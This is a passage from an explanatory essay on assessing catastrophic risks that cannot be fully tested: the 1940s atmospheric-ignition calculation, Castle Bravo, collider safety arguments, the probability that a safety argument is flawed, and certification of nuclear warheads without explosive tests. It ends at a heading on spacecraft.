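At a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, might heat the surrounding air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the next layer of air and spread the reaction. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. Bethe recalled finding it "incredibly unlikely" in an interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

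The Trinity bomb test took place in July 1945. The best-known written argument came a year later, in a secret Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, or LA-602. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the report compares the rates at which the hot air gains and loses energy. Fusion adds energy, but the nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays that escape because air is so transparent to them. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it, the reaction dies out. LA-602 calls the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor.

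Physicists often express such temperatures as energies. At 10 million electronvolts (MeV), or about 116 billion °C, the safety factor is close to its lowest, and the calculation runs roughly as follows.

1. Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. The authors assumed that every reaction releases 17.7 MeV, the yield when the products are a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus).
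2. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The authors therefore used the geometric maximum, a target area of about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ cm², as if any two nuclei that touched would fuse.
3. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei, and at 10 MeV two of them approach each other at about 1.9 × 10⁹ cm per second on average. Multiplying density, area and speed gives about 150,000 reactions per second for each nucleus. Two nuclei share each release of energy, so the gain is about 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond.
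4. The X-ray loss near this temperature is about 1.6 times as large, or some 2.1 MeV per microsecond.

By design, the calculation overstates the danger wherever data were lacking, as in steps 1 and 2. A second version includes the electric repulsion between nuclei, which makes fusion much rarer at lower temperatures and so raises the safety factor there.

The safety factor of only 1.6 applies to a temperature that no bomb could produce in a large enough volume of air. The hot region has to be wide enough to stop the alpha particles inside it, which the report takes to mean a radius of 57 metres. Heating just the nuclei in that sphere to 10 MeV would take as much energy as 23,000 megatons of TNT, about a million times Trinity's yield. A real fireball heats the air to a few million degrees, a temperature at which electrical repulsion keeps almost all the nuclei apart. The report's abstract,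 quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that even with vastly larger bombs, the radiation would draw further energy from the electrons.

The analysis ended less confidently. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that its conclusion, written a year after the test, left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way than those analysed. The conclusion also described further work as highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

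Later work supported LA-602's conclusion. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions, without telling the experimenters what the data were for. According to Wiescher and Langanke, fusion proved less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, and the atmosphere did not ignite. LA-602 overlooked one reaction, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction could not ignite the air, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

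### "Three in a million"

LA-602 gives no probability of catastrophe, but a figure has long circulated. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. According to Kent's account of the interview, Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. The figure itself is uncertain, since Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth as large.

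Bethe rejected the number Buck attributed to Compton. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. When Kent asked him about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe instead blamed Compton, suggesting that he had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look reckless. If he did, the risk he considered barely acceptable amounted to an expected 7,000 deaths in a 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion.

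Kent and Bethe agree that no meaningful calculation could have produced the number. If its reasoning is right, a bounding argument shows that the air cannot ignite. Getting a probability from it requires estimating the chance that the reasoning is wrong, and nobody at Los Alamos is known to have tried.

### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

Los Alamos's reasoning about a later bomb was wrong. On 1 March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

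The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to absorb neutrons and produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated lithium-7, the more plentiful form, as practically inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, so the lithium-7 supplied extra fuel without reducing the number of neutrons.

The designers' nuclear theory was sound, and they could use it to describe the lithium-7 reaction once they knew to look. But a theory predicts the effects only of the reactions that people include in a model. Leaving a reaction out sets its rate to zero, an assumption few physicists would defend explicitly. Other errors did not cancel out the omission, because the extra neutrons and tritium led to further reactions. The first hydrogen-bomb test, in 1952, could not have exposed the mistake because its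 fuel was liquid deuterium, which contains no lithium.

LA-602 was better protected against an overlooked reaction because it calculated an upper limit, whereas the Bravo designers estimated the most likely yield. It already credited every collision between nitrogen nuclei with the largest release of energy. To change the conclusion, an overlooked reaction would have had to add another 60% to that exaggerated total, at a temperature no bomb could reach. This margin covers a missing reaction of ordinary size, but not a wholly different way of burning, which LA-602 left open as a possibility. After correcting their model, the Bravo designers could test again, which laboratories certifying warheads today can no longer do.

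### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

Particle colliders accelerate two beams almost to the speed of light and smash them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, near New York, started up in 2000 and collided heavy nuclei such as gold. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, followed in 2008 and mostly collides protons. The public worried mainly about three possible disasters.

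- *Vacuum decay.* Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If a collision tipped a tiny region into a lower state, the region would expand at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
- *Strangelets.* These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the usual kinds. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them, until it had consumed the Earth.
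- *Black holes.* If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to produce microscopic black holes. A stable one might settle in the Earth and grow.

The main reply was that nature already makes such collisions. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some carry far more energy than any collider can give. When a cosmic-ray proton of energy *E* strikes a proton at rest, most of the energy goes into carrying the products forward. The energy available for making new particles is only about

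√(2*E* · *mc*²)

where *mc*² is the rest energy of a proton, about 0.94 × 10⁹ electronvolts. For *E* = 10¹⁷ electronvolts this gives 1.4 × 10¹³, or 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), the energy for which CERN designed the LHC.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with enough energy to match an LHC collision hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the whole surface and 4.5 billion years, this amounts to more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of the whole experimental programme about 100,000 times. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has undergone it about a billion times.

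This natural experiment is most convincing for vacuum decay, because the bubble would spread in the same way however fast the original particles were moving. Piet Hut and Martin Rees made this argument in 1983. The evidence is weaker for the other two dangers. In a collider the beams meet head-on and their momenta largely cancel, so a heavy new particle may come out slowly enough for the Earth to capture it. The same particle produced by a cosmic ray would be travelling at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through. Biologists face a similar problem when they cite Martian meteorites as evidence about the risk of bringing samples back from Mars.

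### How small a bound is small enough?

Before RHIC started, two groups tried to fix this weakness in the case of strangelets. One, led by Wit Busza, pointed to the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from heavy cosmic-ray nuclei. The other, led by Arnon Dar, considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Some of the resulting strangelets would move slowly and eventually end up in new stars. If such strangelets could destroy stars, astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do.

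Kent lists the resulting bounds for ten years of RHIC operation. The last column multiplies each by the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence and assumptions | Chance of catastrophe below | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Stellar explosions, rapid destruction of the Earth | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
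| Stellar explosions, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

In the first version of its paper, Busza's group wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar's group concluded from its bound of one in 50 million per decade that running RHIC for 500 million years would be safe. But over 500 million years, that bound rises to about one, which rules nothing out. After Kent objected, Busza's group tightened its calculations, removed the reassurance and based its case on theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets. But Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiment partly because of the first version.

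Kent's main criticism was that neither group had asked how small the bound needed to be. He doubted that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. On ordinary principles of risk analysis, a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, because the expected number of deaths is also 120. Álvaro de Rújula, a member of Dar's group, called this multiplication "absurd". But regulators reason in much the same way elsewhere. British radiation rules allowed a nuclear waste site at most a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing a handful of people. Scaled to the world's population, that standard requires an annual risk below one in 10¹⁵, and Kent would lower that to one in 10²² if future generations count equally. Even the least cautious bound in the table is about 2,000 times higher than the one-in-10¹⁵ limit.

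The bounds were also weaker than they looked. Kent noted in 2015 that the Moon figures are based on a danger just large enough to have produced, on average, one fatal strangelet so far. The Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving that danger by luck. By the rule of three, bounds with 95% confidence would be three times as high.

Defenders of the colliders replied that Kent's limits ignored the benefits of the research. Kent accepted this in part, but thought that benefits could justify a risk without making it negligible. Defenders also appealed to the "asteroid test", which treats an artificial risk as acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, around one in a billion per year. Kent answered that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one.

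More importantly, as Kent stresses, these figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. The true risk may well be zero, and a bound may be weak only because the record is short. But when the bound is weak, the record alone cannot justify the experiment, and the remaining confidence has to come from theory.

### Survivors see only survival

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw in the argument from survival. People can only observe a history in which their own planet survived. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that cosmic rays destroy all but one in a million planets within 4.5 billion years. Out of a billion planets, a thousand would survive, and any observers on them would see the same record of survival that people see on Earth. People therefore cannot use that record to tell whether they live in a safe universe or on one of a few lucky planets in a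 dangerous one.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before destruction became likely. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that catastrophes are rare. Ord and colleagues report that the corrected bound on the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year. The correction made the case for safety look stronger, but it depends on a model of how fast planets form and on contested reasoning about observers. When the correction was made, RHIC had already been running for five years on the uncorrected safety argument.

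Distant stars provide better evidence in this respect, because if a process destroyed them but spared the Earth, astronomers would be alive to notice that they were missing.

### Three layers against black holes

The argument that colliders would not create dangerous black holes changed several times. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that in 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could create a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 safety report argued that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned that prediction. Johnson, a legal scholar, thinks this sequence could indicate that the researchers were looking for arguments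 to support a conclusion they had already reached. It also fits a more charitable reading, that they fixed each weakness in the argument as it appeared.

CERN then relied on a long analysis by Giddings and Mangano, *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (2008). Ord and colleagues divide its argument into three layers, each of which matters only if the one before it fails.

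1. *The black holes decay.* Several independent derivations support Hawking radiation. There is also a more general reason. In quantum mechanics a heavy object decays unless some conservation law forbids it, and no known law protects a black hole formed from ordinary particles. Its expected lifetime is about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
2. *If they do not decay, they keep their electric charge.* Most would form from charged quarks. Matter slows charged particles in a well-understood way, so the Earth would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays up to a mass of about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both bodies have survived billions of years of this. The danger remains only if the black holes lose their charge.
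3. *If they are stable and neutral, either they grow too slowly or they would have destroyed dense stars.* The outcome depends on the distance at which gravity starts to behave as if there were extra dimensions. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to grow dangerous inside the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs, the dense remains of stars like the Sun, that are known to be over a billion years old.

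The two ranges in the third layer overlap, so they leave no gap. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible black hole growth for the Earth and the slowest for the stars. The evidence from white dwarfs also covers fast-moving products. Peskin (2008), in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, calls neutral black holes "slippery" because one made by a cosmic ray would shoot through the Earth with only a few glancing collisions. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop it, and the black hole would then consume the star about ten thousand times faster than it would consume the Earth.

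The first two layers depend on related physics, which here strengthens the safety case. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process closely related to Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about the radiation, they are probably also wrong about the loss of charge, and the black holes would remain charged and easy to stop. Dependence between a reactor's pumps, by contrast, weakens the safety case, because whatever disables one pump may disable the others.

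Later statements made the case for safety sound more certain than the analysis did. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an earlier article by Johnson, notes that the argument from white dwarfs depended on eight particular stars. The CERN committee that endorsed the safety report nevertheless spoke of "proof" and of "excluding any possibility" of danger.

The LHC reached 13 TeV in 2015 without causing a catastrophe, which is very weak evidence that it is safe. By the rule of three, 15 years without a catastrophe exclude only an annual risk above 20%, and a slowly growing black hole would not be noticeable yet. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection also applies, since only survivors can observe that no catastrophe happened. The natural experiment with cosmic rays also does not cover every future collider. Peskin notes that cosmic rays become so rare at high energies that they provide little experience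 of collisions above 100 TeV.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe worked from good theory and was certain that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The designers of the Bravo bomb also worked from good theory, but they were wrong about its yield. Ord and colleagues asked how much the possibility of such an error, which they call argument failure, should change a reported probability.

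Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either the catastrophe happens and the argument is sound, or it happens and the argument is not. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(*X* and *A*) equals P(*X*|*A*) · P(*A*), where P(*X*|*A*) is the chance of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. The same holds for "not *A*". This gives

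P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) · P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) · P(not *A*)

A safety report can supply only P(*X*|*A*). Suppose it gives one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The table shows the risk for other inputs.

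| Reported risk | Chance of a flaw | Catastrophe if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

Making the reported risk a million times smaller, as in the second row, barely changes the overall risk, but checking the argument until a flaw is ten times less likely reduces it tenfold.

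To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues separate three things that all have to be right: the theory (*T*), the model that applies it to the case (*M*), and the calculation (*C*). If errors in calculation are independent of the other two,

P(*A*) = P(*T*) · P(*M*|*T*) · P(*C*)

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory was incomplete. Nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The Castle Bravo prediction was wrong because its model was flawed. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. They suggest that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. The argument by Dar's group needs about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the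 chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, over a million times the group's bound on the risk of catastrophe, which is two in a billion per year.

The evidence for these rates is loose. Ord and colleagues also cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, which suggests that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted under close scrutiny. Physicists may do better than biomedical researchers, and the LHC arguments received unusual attention, but journals do not retract every flawed paper. The LHC's own engineering provides a more concrete example of a missed error. During a test in 2007, an LHC magnet unit broke apart because its designers had missed what the head of the laboratory that built it called a "very simple balance of forces". According to Johnson, four engineering reviews had missed it too.

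The remaining number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and most flaws in a proof that the LHC is safe would not make the LHC dangerous. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, the total risk must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument. A physicist might reply that even 0.15% is too high for an event that would require several well-tested principles to fail in just the right way. The formula cannot resolve this disagreement, but it does show which number is in dispute.

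Extra uncertainty could just as well lower a moderate risk estimate as raise it, but it is more likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher.

A more serious objection is that the method forbids everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and any argument that it won't could be wrong. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. This reply works for pencils but is less clear for colliders, because physicists had described mechanisms for a disaster, though they had strong reasons to disbelieve them. Somebody still has to judge how plausible a mechanism must be before the two risks stop cancelling.

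Their other answer is that further arguments can reduce the risk of error, though they never remove it. If two arguments are independent, the safety case fails only if both are wrong. Giddings and Mangano's layered arguments provide this protection for the physics. Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and readers should take the reported risk of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance still gives an overall risk of about one in 10 million.

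Independent arguments ideally come from independent people. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk and another try to demonstrate it, with repeated rounds of mutual criticism. CERN did not do this for the LHC. Four of the five physicists who wrote its 2008 safety review belonged to its own theory division, including Mangano, whose analysis the review relied on. Johnson notes that few qualified outsiders existed, since about half of the world's particle physicists use CERN for their research. In 2010 another of the five, John Ellis, told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion".

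## Nuclear weapons: certifying without explosive tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992. Its warheads have aged in storage since then, and the weapons laboratories must tell the government every year whether those warheads would work. Engineers know how to run explosive tests and ran more than a thousand before 1992, but successive presidents have made the political choice to keep a moratorium. Years in storage cannot replace the tests, because storing a warhead without firing it provides no record of successes.

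The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs a programme called stockpile stewardship, which uses four kinds of evidence instead.

- *Archived tests.* Measurements from past explosions show how the existing designs behaved.
- *Experiments without a nuclear yield.* In subcritical experiments, researchers shock plutonium with chemical explosives but keep it short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also use large lasers to study materials under extreme pressure.
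- *Surveillance.* Technicians take warheads apart, look for signs of ageing and test components, some of them until they fail.
- *Simulation.* Computer codes calculate how a warhead would perform, and scientists check the codes against the other three kinds of evidence.

The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, part of a study completed for Congress in 2008, describes how this evidence reaches the president. The team responsible for a warhead analyses it, and a "red team" that includes people from other laboratories looks for mistakes. The laboratory's director reports to the Secretary of Energy. A separate advisory group reviews the work for the military, which reports to the Secretary of Defense. The two secretaries then write to the president about whether the stockpile is safe and reliable and whether testing is needed.

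Outsiders can review the laboratories' methods but cannot repeat the analysis, because most of the necessary expertise is inside the laboratories. The Academies' committee therefore wanted the laboratories to check each other's warheads with different codes. Such a check can catch many errors, but not an effect missing from both codes, like the nuclear reaction that the designers of Castle Bravo left out of their calculations.

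### Margins and uncertainties

Since 2001 the laboratories have organised much of this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). They divide a warhead's operation into critical steps, and at each step some quantity must exceed a threshold. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* defines the terms as follows.

Let *V* be the best estimate of the quantity at the weak end of its normal range, and *T* the best estimate of the threshold. The margin is *M* = *V* − *T*. The true value may be lower than *V* by as much as *U*₁, and the true threshold may be higher than *T* by as much as *U*₂. The step still succeeds in the worst credible case if

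*V* − *U*₁ > *T* + *U*₂

If *U* is the total uncertainty *U*₁ + *U*₂, this condition is the same as *M* > *U*, or *M*/*U* > 1. The laboratories want the ratio to be well above 1 because they do not know *U* exactly either.

In an invented example, a part must deliver 100 units of energy and the best estimate is that it will deliver 130. The estimate could be 8 units too high and the threshold 7 units too low. Then *M* is 30, *U* is 15 and the ratio *M*/*U* is 2. The table shows how ageing might change the ratio.

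| Situation | *M* | *U* | *M*/*U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New part | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
| After 20 years, losing half a unit a year | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| The same, with the loss uncertain by 5 units | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the part may work, but the laboratory can no longer show that it will. The laboratory could restore confidence by replacing the part or measuring the ageing more precisely.

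Converting the ratio into a probability requires further assumptions. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, and 8 and 7 are each one standard deviation, the new part has about one chance in 400 of falling short. If 8 and 7 are each two standard deviations, the chance is about one in 120 million. In 2008 the laboratories had no agreed convention for how many standard deviations these uncertainties should represent.

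The committee also warned against mixing two kinds of uncertainty, and illustrated the difference with two hypothetical cases. In the first, loose manufacturing makes 10% of devices fail. In the second, the devices are practically identical, but imperfect knowledge of their materials leaves a 10% chance that all of them fail. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first case but leaves it at 90% in the second. An error in the physics is a common-cause failure, like the second case, because it affects the whole stockpile.

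### What the 2008 review found

The committee called QMU "a sound and valuable framework". QMU had encouraged the laboratories to quantify uncertainties as well as margins, and to spend money where uncertainty mattered most. At Los Alamos, it had led to two design changes expected to increase a small margin, and had helped close a nine-year investigation.

But the laboratories had applied QMU only partly. In the 2007 assessment, they explicitly reported margins and uncertainties for just one measure per warhead, the one they assumed was most important. A Sandia representative described Sandia as "one percent QMU-ized".

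The committee had deeper doubts about *U*. The codes left out some physical effects and treated others crudely, and even the fastest computers could not run the best models in enough detail. Where scientists did not understand a process well enough to calculate it, they used four adjustable parameters, or "knobs", which they set to match past tests. The laboratories mostly estimated uncertainty by varying the inputs and seeing how the output changed, which cannot reveal an effect missing from the code. Only comparison with experiment can measure that kind of error, and the committee saw no clear way to judge how far such a comparison applies to an experiment nobody has done. That takes expert judgement, and designers told the committee that fewer people would have the necessary experience without continuing projects and experiments.

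Congress had also asked about a proposed new warhead. The National Research Council, which carried out the study for the Academies, concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without a test if it was "close" enough to tested designs. The council asked the laboratories to find ways to measure that closeness.

### Ageing plutonium

Plutonium decays slowly, and each decay damages the surrounding metal, although the metal partly repairs itself. The pit, the plutonium component of a warhead, reaches the end of its life when ageing has reduced its margin by an unacceptable amount. Its lifetime therefore depends on the margin, *M*, and the uncertainty, *U*. Nobody has a pit to examine that is much older than those in the stockpile.

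Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the laboratories' data in 2006 and found that most types of pit had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* quotes Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, who disagreed "significantly" with this finding because ageing also affects how plutonium interacts with the parts around it. In 2019 JASON again saw no impending problem, but it urged the government to restart pit manufacture quickly as a precaution, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020).

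JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that tests before 2010 showed no relevant degradation, while later ones found some gradual changes. Plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly", and the changes do not call present performance into question. This is good evidence about today's warheads, but predictions for later decades are extrapolations that rest partly on artificially aged samples. JASON expects updated assessments by 2030, despite delays to a new facility for subcritical experiments. It also warns that statistical analysis of old data is risky when the original tests were not designed to detect ageing.

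Congress has required the NNSA to be able to make 80 plutonium pits a year, which involves a large construction programme. The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* suggests that the finding may complicate the agency's case for this work. But a factory would still be valuable because it could make replacements if the prediction of slow decline proves wrong.

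### The ignition campaign

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a $3.5 billion laser at Livermore, gave scientists an unusual chance to check simulations outside the tested range. It fires 192 beams into a small cylinder, whose walls give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outer shell of a tiny capsule, and the rest implodes, squeezing and heating the fusion fuel inside. At ignition, fusion heats the fuel faster than the fuel loses energy, and the burn spreads. Los Alamos calculated the same balance between heating and energy loss for the atmosphere, but at NIF ignition was the goal.

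Livermore planned to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012 but failed. *Inertial Fusion in NNSA* (Quintenz, 2012) reported that the laser pulses and targets had reached the quality that should have been sufficient. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised the views of outside reviewers: the best codes had predicted that the designs would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially, and neither had happened.

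| Quantity | Goal | Result by mid-2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression of the fuel (mass per unit area) | 100% | 85% |
| Implosion speed before mixing cut the yield | 370 km/s | about 300 km/s |
| Pressure in the fuel | 100% | 33–50% |
| Overall ignition score | 1 | 0.1 |

Compression and speed came fairly close to their goals, but the overall score was ten times too low. Fusion depends so steeply on the conditions in the fuel that moderate errors in individual quantities can produce a large error in the overall result. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013), Livermore had fitted the score to hundreds of simulations run with the codes, so that a score of 1 meant even odds of ignition.

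Even simulations run after the shots, with the actual laser pulses and targets, gave yields three to ten times too high. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) describes three causes that later experiments identified. Uneven X-rays distorted the fuel more than expected, the thin membrane that held the capsule in place disturbed the implosion, and in some shots too much shell material mixed into the fuel. For one well-studied shot, the best earlier simulations had overpredicted the yield by a factor of 15. Adding these effects in three dimensions reduced that factor to 1.5. However, the newer simulations explain a result that was already known, which is easier than predicting a new one.

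In 2016 an NNSA review found that there was still no known design that would guarantee ignition. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) quotes Stephen Bodner, a laser-fusion physicist who had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would spoil the implosions. Bodner felt vindicated, and also argued that lasers of this type would not work. He was wrong about the lasers. On 5 December 2022 a NIF shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) gives the record since then as 8.6 megajoules.

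By then the forecasts had improved too. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) report that a week before the shot, Livermore modellers who had corrected their simulations with data from earlier shots put the chance of ignition at 48%, much higher than for any earlier design. One success cannot show that 48% was accurate, but the forecast did identify a promising design. The physics in the simulations is still imperfect. *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (2025) found that capsules reach peak fusion later than simulations predict, probably in part because the codes overestimate some of the X-rays.

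### What the failure means for warheads

In 2017 David Sharp and Merri Wood-Schultz, both retired from Los Alamos, argued that warhead certification carries the same risk as the ignition programme. That programme relied on simulations and experiments on parts of the system until near its end, when trials of the whole system showed that the expectations were wrong. Stockpile stewardship also uses simulations and partial experiments, but it lacks the whole-system trials that could expose a similar mistake.

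The NNSA answered that the weapon codes had better experimental support than the codes used to predict ignition. NNSA official Christopher Deeney conceded in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012) that accurate codes would have led to ignition. But scientists could tie the weapon codes to many past nuclear tests, whereas nobody had ever ignited a capsule in a laboratory. This answer is convincing for an unchanged warhead, because the main evidence that the warhead works is that its design worked when tested, and the code only has to account for small differences.

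The answer weakens as a warhead moves away from what was tested, through ageing, replacement parts or a new design. Scientists have adjusted the codes to fit the old tests, and Sharp and Wood-Schultz point out that only experiments can show whether such a fit holds under different conditions. QMU does not solve this, because an effect missing from the code is also missing from *U*. The ignition campaign therefore gives little reason to doubt the existing stockpile, but strong reason not to certify a substantially new warhead by simulation.

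Experts disagree about how relevant NIF is to weapons. Bodner thinks its conditions differ so much from those in a weapon that extrapolating would be "outrageously irresponsible". If he is right, NIF's failure is also poor evidence against the weapon codes. David Crandall, who helped oversee NIF for the NNSA, disagrees with Bodner and says the failure made weapons scientists more cautious about extrapolating from old tests.

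### The dispute over resuming tests

In October 2025 President Trump told the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is the one that tests nuclear weapons, and that it already does so in many ways without exploding them. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others took it to mean missile flight tests, and later statements by senior officials did not make clear which was meant.

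A few explosive tests would answer some technical questions much better than others. Ten successes in ten tests would still allow a failure rate of about 26% at 95% confidence, so they could not establish high reliability. But a single success would largely rule out a physics error that would make every warhead of a type fail. The drawback of American tests is that other countries would probably test too. The experts in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that this would give those countries a chance to catch up with American knowledge.

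The argument now also involves China, which US officials accuse of conducting small tests in secret. An explosion in a large underground cavity is harder to detect because it shakes the ground less. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegations. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026), published a week after the experiment, reports that the US administration was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites.

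The United States has continued to invest in substitutes for explosive tests. A Wall Street Journal article from September, reposted in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), describes a private fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque that would expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast. The administration has also lifted restrictions on pursuing new warheads. If new designs differ greatly from tested ones, the laboratories will have to certify them under conditions where simulation has the least support.

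## Spacecraft that must work the first time

Engineers often cannot compare a spacecraft with an earlier design that worked when tested, as weapons laboratories can with an ageing warhead, because each probe to a new destination is partly a new machine. Its first full trial is the mission itself, but the outcome then shows everyone whether the engineers were right.

### How a team justifies a first flight

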